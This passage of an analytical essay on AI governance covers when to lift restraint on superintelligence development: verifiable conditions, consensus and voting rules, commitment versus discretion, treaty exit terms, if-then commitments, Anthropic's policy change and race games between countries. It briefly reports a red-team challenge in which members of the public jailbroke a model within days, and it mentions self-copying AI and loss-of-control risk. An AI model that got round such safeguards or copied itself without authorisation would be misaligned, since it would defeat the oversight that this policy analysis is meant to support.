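| Progress in preparedness | high | medium | medium | low |
| A global AI development project | medium | high | low | low |
| Conditions to be specified later | not graded | not graded | high | medium |

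(For an agreement with no condition, the text of Finke's paper calls precedent low, although the table calls it medium.)

No condition for lifting restraint is both highly accurate and easy to verify. Anyone can check whether five years have passed, but that is no evidence of safety. Progress in preparedness, which includes safety research and society's ability to cope with AI, is much closer to what matters, but people can honestly disagree about how much progress is enough.

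Measures of preparedness tend to become less accurate as they are made easier to use. Finke describes an experiment, credited to Zou and colleagues (2025), in which testers tried to make an AI system produce harmful answers. In about 3,000 hours of work, no tester succeeded on all ten test cases. A treaty could easily have adopted that result as its condition for raising the cap. But when the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A company that wanted the cap raised would have a strong reason to prefer the first test, which was easier to pass.

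A condition based on the absence of incidents has the same problem. Opponents of AI could deliberately cause incidents to keep the limits in place, and a period without incidents under strict limits is weak evidence of what would happen without those limits. Finke acknowledges both points, so the medium grade for accuracy seems too high.

A global AI project, one of the conditions Scher and colleagues suggest, is easy to verify, but it would only make safer decisions possible and would still need standards for its own next steps. It would also have the same body build AI and decide what to build, which Carlsmith's neutral evaluator is meant to avoid.

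In an ideal regime, sovereignty and precedent would matter much less, because every country would comply without needing precedents to reassure it. Countries would also trust each other's evidence. But they could still disagree about whether someone had met a vague condition, so accuracy and verifiability would still conflict. Finke recommends giving a new organisation five years to write the conditions while the limits are already in force, since researchers would know more by then, but this only postpones the problem.

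Another approach is to restrict dangerous capabilities directly, such as an AI's ability to copy itself without help. Finke notes that a limit that captured the danger itself would not need a condition for relaxing it. But nobody has yet defined these capabilities in a way that developers could not evade.

### Scientific consensus and public support

The best-known standard for lifting restraint is in the Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025, which tens of thousands of people signed. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only when there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and when the public strongly supports going ahead.

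The demand for consensus doesn't specify how small a risk counts as safe, or how much delay would be too much. Under the waiting rule, in the example with 10% safety progress, the acceptable risk is 1% for civilisation and 7% for individuals. Some scientists might call a 1% risk of catastrophe safe, though many would not, and hardly anyone would call a 7% risk safe. The Statement therefore suits people who give great weight to future generations better than people who care only about those alive now.

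Waiting for consensus also takes longer than acting on an average estimate. Suppose most experts put the risk of launching now at 20%, while a cautious minority puts it at 60%. Both groups expect research to reduce the risk by 10% a year. The table compares launching when the majority considers the risk acceptable with waiting until the minority agrees.

| Background risk | Launch | Chance of a good outcome if the majority is right | If the minority is right |
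|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | after 30 years, when the majority agrees | 96.1% | 94.2% |
| 0.1% | after 41 years, when the minority agrees too | 95.7% | 95.0% |
| 0.75% | after 10.5 years, when the majority agrees | 86.0% | 73.1% |
| 0.75% | after 21.5 years, when the minority agrees too | 83.1% | 79.2% |

For both background risks, waiting for the minority is better than launching on the earlier date if the minority has at least about a one-in-three chance of being right. Consensus is therefore a reasonable standard when the dissenters have a strong case, but a poor one if it lets a small group with weak arguments postpone a launch for a decade. Carlsmith's warning against requiring near-total agreement applies to the latter. The Statement does not define "broad", though the word leaves room for a sensible reading.

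Who belongs to the scientific community matters too. The campaigner Holly Elmore, who supports an international treaty to pause frontier AI, points out that most people developing AI work in the industry or depend on it. Academics outside it cannot keep up, because peer-reviewed research usually covers models that are at least a year old. She expects a pause to give independent researchers time to study the systems and form a legitimate consensus. If so, a consensus reached during a pause would be worth more than one reached at today's pace. The consensus Manheim proposes is easier to reach, because he would relax the rules for each kind of system separately, once experts agreed it was safe.

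Experts can estimate the danger from AI and how quickly research reduces it, but they have no special authority to decide how to weigh the lives of older people against those of the young, or the lives of both against those of future generations. Public support for a decision can give those choices legitimacy that the waiting rule alone cannot.

But the public may want a much stricter standard than the rule supports. A comment under the forum post *Statement on Superintelligence* (plex, 2025) cites a poll in which 64% opposed developing superhuman AI without proof first, while 5% supported fast, unregulated development. If people keep that view after hearing the downsides of delay, a regime that respects public opinion will wait longer than is optimal in the models. The poll is only weak evidence that their view would hold, since agreeing with a general demand for proof is different from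 choosing between a 1% risk now and another ten years of waiting.

### The unilateralist's curse

When several parties share the decision, the number of votes required can matter as much as the evidence. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The unilateralist’s curse and the case for a principle of conformity*, consider a group whose members all want what is best for the group, and where each can take an action that affects everyone. If each acts on their own judgement, the action happens more often than it should, because only one member has to overestimate its value. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, begins with the similar "winner's curse" at auctions, where the highest bidder often pays too much.

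Suppose five countries judge whether a proposed step is worthwhile. Each is wrong 10% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. If the step is harmful and any one country may go ahead, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.9⁵ = 41%.

A veto has the opposite effect. If the step is worthwhile but all five must approve it, the chance that at least one wrongly objects is also 41%. The table shows the rules in between.

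| Approvals needed | A harmful step goes ahead | The group blocks a worthwhile step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 8% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

A simple majority makes the fewest mistakes, but some mistakes are worse than others. Suppose a harmful step adds 20 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe, while blocking a worthwhile one causes a year's delay. If half of all proposals are harmful, requiring four of the five votes gives the smallest loss, whether the background risk is 0.1% or 0.75%. Unanimity does worse because it blocks too many good proposals, and a simple majority does worse because it approves too many bad ones.

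Repeated applications strengthen the case for a supermajority. If a developer submits the same harmful proposal every year for ten years, and the countries judge it afresh each time, the chance that a simple majority approves it at least once is about 8%. If approval requires four votes, the chance is about 0.5%. Evaluators can lower both figures by treating earlier refusals as evidence.

A voting rule does little to prevent a mistake that all the voters share, such as when five countries rely on the same flawed safety test. A regime therefore gains more from independent evaluations than from extra voters who read the same report.

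Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, which discourages people from acting alone in such cases. The forum post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* disputes the principle, noting that Bostrom and colleagues admit the historical record does not support it. But history is a weak guide here, because people could usually recover from the mistakes of someone acting alone, and they might not recover from losing control of superintelligence.

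### Stopping and restarting

A unanimity rule favours whatever is already happening. If all five countries must agree to stop development, any one of them can keep it going, which brings back the unilateralist's curse and can make the regime too reckless. If restarting also requires unanimity, a single country can prolong the halt, and the regime can become too cautious.

Requiring four votes for development to go ahead at any time is more consistent. Two objections would then stop it, and restarting it would take four approvals. A mistaken halt would cause some delay, but a failure to stop might be impossible to undo. On these numbers, letting a single country order a halt would go too far, since false alarms would stop 41% of worthwhile steps.

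Existing law and proposals for restarting development tend to favour unanimous consent. If a treaty has no rules for ending it, international law generally requires all parties to consent to ending it. Finke wants all parties to agree on the conditions for relaxing the limits, so that the conditions are neither too lax nor too strict, but would accept agreement among a chosen group if unanimity seemed unlikely. Scher and colleagues propose an executive council that starts with only the United States and China, because an agreement is easier to adjust when few parties have to consent. If each country had an independent 10% chance of misjudging a step and both had to approve it, they would allow a harmful step 1% of the time and block a worthwhile one 19% of the time.

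Delegating to experts makes more sense for stopping AI development than for restarting it. When AI progress is very fast, a small technical body can order a halt before governments can meet, and governments can reverse the order if it is wrong. Speed matters less for a restart, and the decision involves value judgments that experts have no mandate to make. It would make sense for experts to certify the evidence and leave the final vote to governments.

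Finke describes the difficulty of letting an expert council make the final decision on lifting the limits. The council could estimate the chance of catastrophe over the next 25 years with and without the limits, and recommend ending them once they no longer make much difference to that chance. (Finke's sentence reverses the comparison, apparently by mistake.) But countries might be more or less cautious than the council, or care more about unemployment than about rogue AI. Finke suggests that the council could instead judge whether researchers had solved a list of specific problems, much like the prize problems in mathematics. This would give the council less discretion, but only if governments could agree on the list.

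### Whose values decide

Even under an ideal regime, with full compliance, rational decisions and no side effects, people can still disagree about values. Rational people with the same evidence can want different launch dates because they differ in what they have to lose and in how much they care about future people.

Suppose five equally large groups of people have 10, 25, 40, 55 and 70 years left on average. With a starting risk of 50%, safety progress of 10% a year and constant death rates, they would prefer to wait 0, 5.6, 9.2, 11.8 and 13.9 years before launch. If they vote repeatedly on whether to launch, a simple majority will approve it after 9.2 years, a four-fifths majority after 11.8, and a unanimous vote after 13.9. Now suppose the last group cares mainly about humanity's long future, and so uses the background risk to civilisation instead of its own death rate. It would then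 wait 39 years, which delays a unanimous vote to 39 years but leaves the dates under both majority rules unchanged. The voting rule therefore partly determines whose values prevail, even when everyone judges the risk correctly.

In a footnote to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes two ways a delay might never end. People may put off a frightening decision each time it comes up. An ideal regime rules out that inconsistency, but Bostrom thinks even consistent people could delay indefinitely if those in power are always healthy and fairly young. They would prefer to wait for decades, and by then a new generation with the same preference would have replaced them. He is most concerned about this where one international body has broad discretion over timing.

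Such a delay would still end under the simple waiting rule, because earlier research would lower the AI risk each new generation faced until it eventually reached a level that generation considered acceptable. Endless delay would require, for example, a standard that keeps rising or a preference for never building superintelligence. The stipulation that people decide rationally excludes a standard that rises without good reason, but it still allows people to prefer a world without superintelligence.

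### People without frontier AI

Most countries do not build frontier AI, but everyone would suffer from a catastrophe. A council of the United States and China would represent only about a fifth of the world's population. Scher and colleagues defend starting with these two countries because that is where power over AI lies. They would add states with significant power or particular influence over AI development, but this would still exclude most poor countries.

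Elmore thinks even a treaty between the two would be an improvement, because governments represent more people than AI companies do. She would prefer oversight by a body such as the United Nations, where democratic countries could speak for their citizens and negotiate with the rest. That would include many more governments, though people living under a dictatorship would have little say in how their government voted.

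If each country had one vote, small states could together outvote countries containing most of humanity, while votes in proportion to population would give the largest countries great power. A double majority avoids both extremes by requiring the support of enough countries and enough of the population. The Council of the European Union, for example, passes many laws with the support of at least 55% of member states representing at least 65% of the population. In an ideal regime, states that lose such a vote would still comply.

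Excluding people from the decision can also bias the launch date. Bostrom argues that the poor, the sick and the old generally gain from an earlier launch, which implies that a council of comfortable, healthy people may wait too long by those groups' standards. Countries without AI industries would share fully in the risk of a launch, but unless the regime promised them a share of the benefits, the leading states could keep them. Elmore asks how a regime should distribute those benefits, and points to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which offered countries without nuclear weapons help with civilian nuclear power.

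People who do not yet exist cannot vote under any of these rules. Their interests count only if living voters care about them or the regime requires evaluators to use a standard that includes those interests. In the example with five groups, one group representing future people could change the date only if it had a veto.

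## Binding rules and room to change course

A regime has to settle how far today's decisions bind later voters. Its founders could fix a five-year pause that nobody may shorten, or let officials lift the pause once the evidence looks good enough. A fixed pause wastes time if researchers make AI safe before the five years are up, but officials who can lift a pause may do so too soon if they misjudge the evidence or give in to pressure.

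### When keeping options open costs nothing

A single rational decision-maker whose aims never change has no obvious reason to bind herself. If her original plan still looks best in two years, she will follow it anyway, and if new evidence favors a different plan, she will be glad she can change course. Fischer (1988) explains that the case for fixed monetary rules looked weak until 1977 for the same reason, since a central bank with discretion could always adopt any desirable policy.

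Commitment removes some later choices, so it is useful only if this picture is incomplete. Commercial pressure or fear may bias the later decision, the decision-maker's aims may change, or other people may have to act now on a promise about what she will do later.

In an ideal regime people decide rationally when to start and stop, which rules out bias, but their aims can still change. In the earlier example with a starting risk of 20% and safety progress of 10% a year, suppose the founders care mainly about humanity's long future and plan to wait 30 years. After ten and a half years, successors who care only about people then alive take over and want to launch at once, at a risk of 7%. Binding them to the original date raises civilisation's chance of a good outcome from 93% to 97%, but lowers from 93% to 86% the chance that a person alive at the handover will live to see a safe launch.

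The founders and their successors are both rational, but they disagree about values. A binding rule in this case settles the disagreement in the founders' favour, and the successors could fairly ask why the founders' values should prevail.

### Promises that become tempting to break

In *Rules Rather than Discretion*, Kydland and Prescott (1977) greatly weakened the case for policy discretion. They showed that a government can do worse by always choosing what is best at the time than by following a rule, even if everyone shares its aims and it knows exactly what its policies do. This problem is called time inconsistency, because the plan that was best in advance is no longer the best choice when the time comes to carry it out.

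Their simplest version has two periods. The government sets one policy now (π₁) and another later (π₂). People make decisions in both periods (x₁ and x₂), and their early decisions depend partly on the policy they expect later. A government planning ahead would take that influence into account. Once the second period arrives, though, x₁ lies in the past. A government that simply does what is best from then on leaves this term out of its calculation:

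(∂X₁/∂π₂) × (∂S/∂x₁ + ∂S/∂x₂ × ∂X₂/∂x₁).

S is society's welfare, and X₁ and X₂ describe how people's decisions respond to policy. The first factor measures how much the expected later policy changes early behaviour, and the second measures how much that change affects society's welfare. If either is zero, leaving policymakers free to choose the later policy when the time comes does no harm.

One of their examples is a flood plain where nobody should build. If people knew that the government would never put up dams there, they would not build. But they know that once houses exist, the government will find it worthwhile to protect them, so they build the houses and the government builds the dams. Another example is patents. Once an invention exists, it is efficient to let everyone copy it, but inventors who expected this would invent less. Kydland and Prescott stress that such problems arise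 even when the government considers the whole future at every step, because nothing makes it consider how people's earlier decisions depended on what they expected it to do.

Both problems could arise in an ideal regime. Companies might build large data centres during a pause, expecting the regime to end the pause sooner to avoid the cost of leaving them idle. A limit on construction would prevent this, much like a law against building on the flood plain.

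The patent problem could affect safety research. Suppose a company can do research that costs it 4 units and is worth 10 to the world. It expects the research to earn it an approval worth 6, so it goes ahead. After the research is done, a little more delay would be worth 1 unit to the world but would cut the approval's value to the company from 6 to 3. A regime that decides case by case takes the extra delay. A company that foresees this expects to get back only 3 of the 4 units it would spend, so it does no research. The world loses 10 units because the regime could not commit to forgoing a gain of 1. This can happen even with full compliance, because the research is optional.

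So even an ideal regime has some use for binding itself, chiefly by promising to approve developers who meet an announced standard. If the regime expects many more applications, it has its own reason to keep that promise, since breaking it would discourage later research. This reason weakens as the final approval gets closer, because fewer applicants remain to discourage.

### A minimum with freedom above it

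If the likely problem is bias, the founders can leave later officials some freedom and remove only the choices that bias makes dangerous. Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, work out how to do this for a person who is tempted to save too little. Ahead of time, she wants to divide her money between spending now (c) and later (k) to maximise

θU(c) + W(k),

where U and W measure the value of spending in each period, and θ is how urgent her present needs turn out to be. When the time comes, she will instead maximise θU(c) + βW(k). If β is below 1, she gives the future less weight than she had planned. She has to decide in advance which choices to leave herself.

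If β is 1, she should keep every option. If outsiders could verify θ, she could write a contract that set her spending for each level of need, and temptation would do no damage. The difficult case is when β is below 1 and only she can observe θ.

Amador and colleagues find that she should then give herself no freedom in the cases where she feels the greatest urge to spend. In those cases she wants to spend more than even the highest possible need would justify, so her choice reflects temptation and not information. Often the best arrangement is very simple: a minimum level of saving, with complete freedom to save more. It is best when the probability of higher needs does not fall off too steeply, or more exactly when

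θf′(θ)/f(θ) ≥ −(2 − β)/(1 − β)

up to the level of need where the minimum takes effect, with f the probability density of θ. At β = 0.9 the right-hand side is −11, which most common distributions satisfy, and at β = 0.5 it is −3, which is more demanding. The stronger the temptation, the higher the minimum should be.

*Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"* (Ambrus and Egorov, 2013) corrected two of the earlier results. It showed that the best arrangement can include "money burning" in more cases than Amador and colleagues had thought. Money burning means allowing a tempting choice only if the person also wastes some resources. A comparable rule for AI might let a government end a pause early only after a slow and expensive procedure, which would discourage it from trying on weak grounds.

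The same reasoning suggests a minimum length for a pause. Suppose the best length is equally likely to be anything from zero to ten years, and only later officials will know which. Industry pressure makes them prefer a pause that is too short by a fixed number of years (the bias), or no pause if the bias exceeds the best length. The founders want to minimise the average squared error, which gives large mistakes extra weight. If the bias is five years or less, the best minimum equals the bias. The table gives the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) under three rules.

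| Officials' bias | Best minimum | Error with a free hand | Error with the best minimum | Error with a fixed five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 0 years | 0 years | 2.9 years |
| 1 year | 1 year | 1.0 years | 0.9 years | 2.9 years |
| 2 years | 2 years | 1.9 years | 1.7 years | 2.9 years |
| 4 years | 4 years | 3.4 years | 2.7 years | 2.9 years |
| 5 years | 5 years | 4.1 years | 2.9 years | 2.9 years |

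When the officials' bias is small, a minimum pause makes little difference. Even giving them full discretion works better than fixing the date until the bias reaches about 3.3 years. At five years, the founders gain nothing from the officials' judgement, and the best rule is a fixed pause.

Unlike a tempted saver, who always errs by spending too soon, officials might also err by keeping a pause going too long, because the public is frightened or because they are young and healthy and lose little by waiting. A minimum length wouldn't prevent that. A maximum would, but it could force a launch that everyone knew to be dangerous. Requiring a fresh vote at regular intervals after the minimum has passed would be safer.

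Squared error also gives the same penalty to a pause two years too short as to one two years too long. If ending a pause early could cause an irreversible catastrophe, the minimum should be higher than in the table. Governments can also usually undo what they have agreed, unlike a saver who puts money into an account she cannot open.

### A review after two years

A simple example shows how reliable a review has to be before it is better than a fixed pause. Suppose the regime plans to pause for five years and could hold a review at year two, with a 60% chance that AI will be safe by then. If it is safe, continuing the pause wastes three years. If it is not, lifting the pause early does as much harm as 50 years of delay.

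Sticking to five years whatever happens has an expected cost of

0.6 × 3 = 1.8.

A review that always recognises a safe case, but wrongly lifts the pause in an unsafe one with probability e, has an expected cost of

0.4 × 50 × e = 20e.

The review is better if e, the probability that it wrongly lifts the restriction in an unsafe case, is below 9%. If it also misses a safe case with probability f, e must be below 9% × (1 − f). A review that missed one safe case in five would have to wrongly lift the restriction in less than 7.2% of unsafe cases to be better.

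The figure of 50 units depends on whose interests count. For civilisation, with a background risk of 0.1% a year, 50 years of delay are about as bad as an extra five percentage points of AI risk. People alive now face a background risk of 0.75% a year, so for them a delay of less than seven years is as bad as those five points. The table gives the highest error rate at which the review is still better than the fixed pause.

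| Risk added by lifting an unsafe case early | Background risk of 0.1% | Background risk of 0.75% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percentage points | 9% | 68% |
| 20 percentage points | 2.3% | 17% |

People who give great weight to future generations should therefore demand a far more reliable review before giving up a fixed pause. For people with other values, even a poor review is worth having.

Better procedures can make the review reliable enough to outperform the fixed pause. A single reviewer who is wrong 10% of the time in each direction has an expected loss of 2.2 units, compared with 1.8 for the fixed pause. Requiring four of five independent reviewers with the same error rate to agree before the pause ends lowers the expected loss to about 0.16.

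*Commitment vs. Flexibility with Costly Verification*, a later economic analysis, considers what happens when the decision-maker's evidence can be audited at a price. It shows that if the audit is cheap enough, the best rule is a threshold with an escape clause. The decision-maker may choose freely on one side of a limit, and may go beyond it only after an audit confirms the reason. For a pause, this would mean a minimum length that officials could shorten if independent auditors confirmed the safety case. Suppose the original review wrongly lifts the pause in 15% of unsafe cases, for a loss of 3 units. If an audit costs 0.5 units and reduces that rate to 3%, the loss from errors falls to 0.6 and the total to 1.1, which makes the review better than the fixed pause instead of worse.

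### How states leave treaties

Finke surveys the exit terms of earlier treaties that limited dangerous technologies or pollution. Five of them show the range:

| Treaty | Duration | How a member can leave | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| START, on nuclear arsenals (1991) | 15 years, renewable for 5 | 6 months' notice, after extraordinary events | the Soviet Union broke up, and later treaties followed |
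| Washington Naval Treaty, on warships (1922) | about 14 years, then until a member gives notice | 2 years' notice, no reason needed | Japan gave notice in 1934, and the treaty ended in 1936 |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, or NPT (1968) | 25 years at first, unlimited since 1995 | 3 months' notice, after extraordinary events | North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 |
| ABM Treaty, on missile defences (1972) | unlimited | 6 months' notice, after extraordinary events | the United States left in 2002 |
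| Montreal Protocol, on the ozone layer (1987) | unlimited | 1 year's notice, after the first 4 years | no member has left |

(The table corrects two slips in Finke's survey, which puts the NPT's notice period at six months and in one place gives the naval treaty a 24-year term.)

None of the treaties Finke surveys defines success or ends when members achieve it. Their exit clauses let a member leave while the problem still exists. An AI treaty would need both an exit clause and conditions for relaxing its rules, because a country's decision to leave is no evidence that AI has become safe.

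The requirement to cite "extraordinary events" has been a weak restraint on withdrawal because the member that wants to leave judges whether such events have occurred. When the United States left the ABM Treaty, President Bush said the treaty hindered the country's defences against terrorists and rogue states. Many governments still refuse to recognise North Korea's withdrawal from the NPT, but North Korea built nuclear weapons anyway.

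A country can also stop cooperating without formally leaving. New START, the last of the treaties that followed START, had a ten-year term, and the United States and Russia extended it for five years shortly before it ran out. Russia later suspended its participation, accusing the United States of breaking the rules, and the treaty has since expired.

The Montreal Protocol has lasted best, although members can leave it on a year's notice without giving a reason. Its members first agreed in the Vienna Convention of 1985 to study the problem, and added binding limits two years later. They can tighten the limits as the science develops. Affordable substitutes for the banned chemicals made staying in relatively cheap, which may explain more of the treaty's success than the exit terms do. A limit on frontier AI might be much more expensive for governments to accept.

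Even without an exit clause, international law lets a state leave a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the members did not foresee the change, it affects an essential basis of their consent, and it radically transforms their remaining obligations. Finke finds it hard to predict what would qualify for AI, but thinks a change would likely qualify if it gave a country outside the agreement a realistic chance of overtaking its members. A treaty that provided for this case would avoid a dispute over whether the change was fundamental.

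### Finke's recommended terms

Finke recommends an agreement that would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it. If the members could not agree on conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A member could also withdraw after extraordinary events, with four months' notice.

The four-month notice period is based on a hypothetical scenario in which a country outside the agreement, previously far behind, buys enough chips for a training run at the permitted limit and starts building a data centre. Members need to be able to respond before it catches up. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months, so members should not have to wait longer than that. Finke cites a study of 86 international agreements, about 28% of which had shorter notice periods.

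He adds that the figure would change if construction became faster, or if members could reliably predict or prevent a build-up elsewhere. He would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outside country could realistically develop frontier AI. By that reasoning, an ideal regime should have no such clause, since it would include every country capable of developing frontier AI.

Finke gives no comparable reason for choosing five years and two years. The more serious weakness is that the members have to agree on an extension, so one reluctant government could let the limits lapse with no evidence that the danger has passed. In the review example, two more years of unnecessary delay cause a loss of 2 units, and lifting the limits too soon causes a loss of 50. If the extension would prevent the larger loss, it is worthwhile whenever the chance that AI is still unsafe is above about 4%. It would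 be better to extend the agreement automatically and require a vote to end it.

### Sunset clauses, triggers and if-then commitments

A sunset clause ends a rule on a fixed date unless someone renews it. It prevents a temporary power from becoming permanent through inertia, and it may persuade hesitant governments to accept the rule. But the date has no connection to safety. Finke warns that developers who expect the limits to lapse could spend the last months preparing for a burst of work, and that interested parties would concentrate their lobbying on the renewal vote. A sunset clause has little purpose in an ideal regime, where restraint has no side effects and people end it when they should.

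A rule can also respond to events. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* distinguishes rules that require the same action in all circumstances from rules that set out in advance how the response will vary with circumstances. An automatic trigger, such as a limit on compute that tightens once AI speeds up research beyond a certain point, is a simple example of the second kind. A trigger based on a badly chosen measure will go off too early or too late. Like powers delegated to experts, triggers are better suited to tightening limits than to loosening them, because officials can undo an unnecessary restriction more easily than a catastrophe.

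Under an if-then commitment, a developer must have certain protections in place if its AI model has a certain capability, and will delay if they are not ready. Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, describes this general form in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). Developers can make such commitments voluntarily, and regulators could enforce them.

His main example concerns weapons of mass destruction. If a model could guide a malicious person through making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon, with a substantial chance of success, then its developer must meet two requirements. It must reliably prevent even determined users from getting such help from the model, and it must make it very unlikely that terrorists could steal the model's files. A developer that cannot do both should not release the model, or even store it.

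People who disagree about how soon AI will become dangerous can still agree on such a rule. Those who expect the capability soon will expect the protections soon, and those who think it will never arrive will expect to pay for little more than testing. The rule also gives companies a reason to prepare the protections early, to avoid having to stop and wait for them.

Both halves are hard to put into practice. The most direct test would ask people without expertise to make a weapon with the model's help, which is out of the question. Karnofsky describes safer substitutes, such as laboratory tasks with a harmless organism, or questions taken from conversations between novices and human experts. The easiest tests to run only ask the model about chemistry and biology. Failing them is good evidence that a model could not stand in for an expert, but passing them is much weaker evidence that it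 could.

Testers may also miss an ability that better prompting or extra tools would reveal. Karnofsky therefore recommends a buffer that makes the protections compulsory when tests suggest the capability is near.

In the terms of Amador and colleagues, an if-then commitment assumes that outsiders can verify the relevant facts. To the extent that they can, developers no longer have to choose between commitment and flexibility, because the rule specifies how restrictions change with the evidence. For loss of control, though, the evidence that matters most in deciding whether to lift a restriction is also the weakest, because it is harder to test whether a model would do something than whether it can.

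### Anthropic's change of policy

Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, earlier versions included that commitment and matched levels of capability with the protections needed to keep risk acceptable.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do whatever happens from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says the company cannot commit to the latter alone because of competition. If one developer paused while others continued, it argues, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The company keeps some commitments that depend on competitors doing the same. Its new safety roadmap contains public goals instead of firm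 promises, and the company will report its progress toward those goals.

According to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic drops binding AI safety pledge in revised policy*, Anthropic would still consider a delay if it had a significant lead, or strong evidence that all developers of highly capable models were taking robust precautions. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a board member who contrasted the more flexible approach with "tying [ourselves] to the mast". Odysseus had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them, which is a fair description of what a commitment is supposed to do.

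Competition was one difficulty, and vague thresholds were another. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) said it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed one of the thresholds for AI research, and that doing so required more subjective judgement than it would like. Version 3.0 then defined a threshold as compressing two years of AI progress into one. Readers pointed out that this was ambiguous, and the company clarified in version 3.1 that it meant progress in AI capabilities, not the productivity of researchers. A binding rule with such a vague trigger would have led to arguments about whether anyone had broken it.

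Version 3.1 also made clear that Anthropic can still pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate, but rivals and governments cannot rely on that as they could on a promise. The blogger Zvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders think the company broke its commitments, and that some now regard all safety promises by AI companies as worthless.

Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge is good evidence that a company's promise to itself is weak, since the company can rewrite it when keeping it becomes difficult. It is much weaker evidence against commitment in an ideal regime, where every developer would be under the same restriction and Anthropic's main reason for dropping the pledge would disappear. Because competition was foreseeable, the earlier policy could also have made the pledge conditional on what rivals did from the start, though a conditional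 pledge would have reassured people less.

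## What changes when states can cheat, leak or refuse

Anthropic gave up its pledge to pause mainly because of competition, and governments have the same problem. When governments can't count on each other to comply, each one's best choice depends partly on what it expects its rivals to do.

### The two-country game

Carlsmith's two-country example gives each country's estimate of the extinction risk (50% if it builds alone, 60% if its rival gets there first, 10% if both wait) but puts no numbers on the worlds that follow. Suppose a country values a world it leads at 1, a shared order at 0.65, a world its rival leads at 0.3 and extinction at 0. If both rush, each has an even chance of winning. (These values are illustrative.)

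Each outcome is worth the chance of survival multiplied by the value of the world that survives. Joint waiting is worth 0.9 × 0.65 = 0.585, and a joint rush is worth

½ × (0.5 × 1) + ½ × (0.4 × 0.3) = 0.31.

| The country's choice | If the rival waits | If the rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0.585 | 0.12 |
| Rush | 0.50 | 0.31 |

With these values the game is still a stag hunt, since each country does better by matching its rival, whether the rival waits or rushes. The name comes from a story in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all take part, but each can catch a hare alone.

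If the shared order is worth less than about 0.56, joint waiting is worth less than the 0.50 a country gets by rushing alone. The example then becomes a prisoner's dilemma, in which rushing is better whatever the rival does. If the shared order is worth less than about 0.34, a country would prefer a joint rush to joint waiting and would have no reason to sign an agreement.

In a prisoner's dilemma, an agreement has to make cheating unprofitable, through penalties or the threat of a renewed race. In a stag hunt, nobody gains by cheating on a partner who complies, so the agreement mainly has to convince each side that the other will comply. This can still be difficult, because on the table's numbers a country should wait only if it thinks its rival is at least 69% likely to wait. Carlsmith warns that pessimism can be self-fulfilling here, since a country that assumes its rival will rush gives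 the rival a reason to rush.

### Mistaken beliefs about the danger

Each country in the example thinks its own project is safer than its rival's, and they can't both be right. If both put the risk at 55% no matter which builds first, a country needs to be only 54% confident that its rival will wait before it is better off waiting too. Correcting this overconfidence would make cooperation easier without changing the treaty.

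The next table shows how the game changes for a country that thinks AI is fairly safe. It keeps the same values for each kind of world and changes only the believed risk of extinction.

| Believed risk if it builds, if the rival builds, if both wait | Both wait | Rush alone | Wait alone | Both rush | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 60%, 10% | 0.585 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.31 | stag hunt |
| 20%, 25%, 5% | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.23 | 0.51 | prisoner's dilemma |
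| 0%, 0%, 0% | 0.65 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.65 | no gain from an agreement |

A government with the beliefs in the last row will rush whatever its rival does, so the rival does better by rushing too, even if the rival fears extinction. Both countries can therefore end up racing because one government holds a false belief.

Katja Grace of AI Impacts reaches a similar result with a simpler game. If building AI has a 50% chance of destroying everything, each player wants to copy the other. If the danger is very small, the game becomes an ordinary arms race. If destruction is nearly certain, nobody has a reason to build even when others do, and she suggests that spreading good information could then achieve much of what coordination would.

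In the two-country example, a country whose rival rushes does best to rush too, unless a second project adds a lot of danger. Carlsmith mentions this possibility, since one country's safety work might fail where the other's succeeds. With the values used here, a country would do better to let its rival go ahead alone only if the extinction risk from both rushing were above about 83%.

### How long a country has to respond

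A government that wants to wait also needs time to respond if its rival cheats. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models how that time changes during a pause. The main assumptions are:

- One country leads, and a follower is six months behind.
- The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, which is the spread of ideas from the leader. At first, diffusion provides 81% of its progress.
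- Both countries' compute doubles every six months, even during a pause. Because extra compute brings diminishing returns, their capacity for research doubles only once a year.
- During a joint pause both countries stop making AI more capable and continue safety research.

If the leader stops and the follower continues, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, twice its original lag. Diffusion weakens as the gap closes because fewer of the leader's ideas remain to copy, so the follower has to close the rest of the gap through its own slower research.

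During a joint pause, the capability gap stays the same but unused compute accumulates. A follower that starts cheating after a year has twice the research capacity it had on the first day, so it closes the gap in 8.6 months. After two years, it needs only 5.7 months. By then the leader still appears just as far ahead, but has less than half as long to detect the breach and respond.

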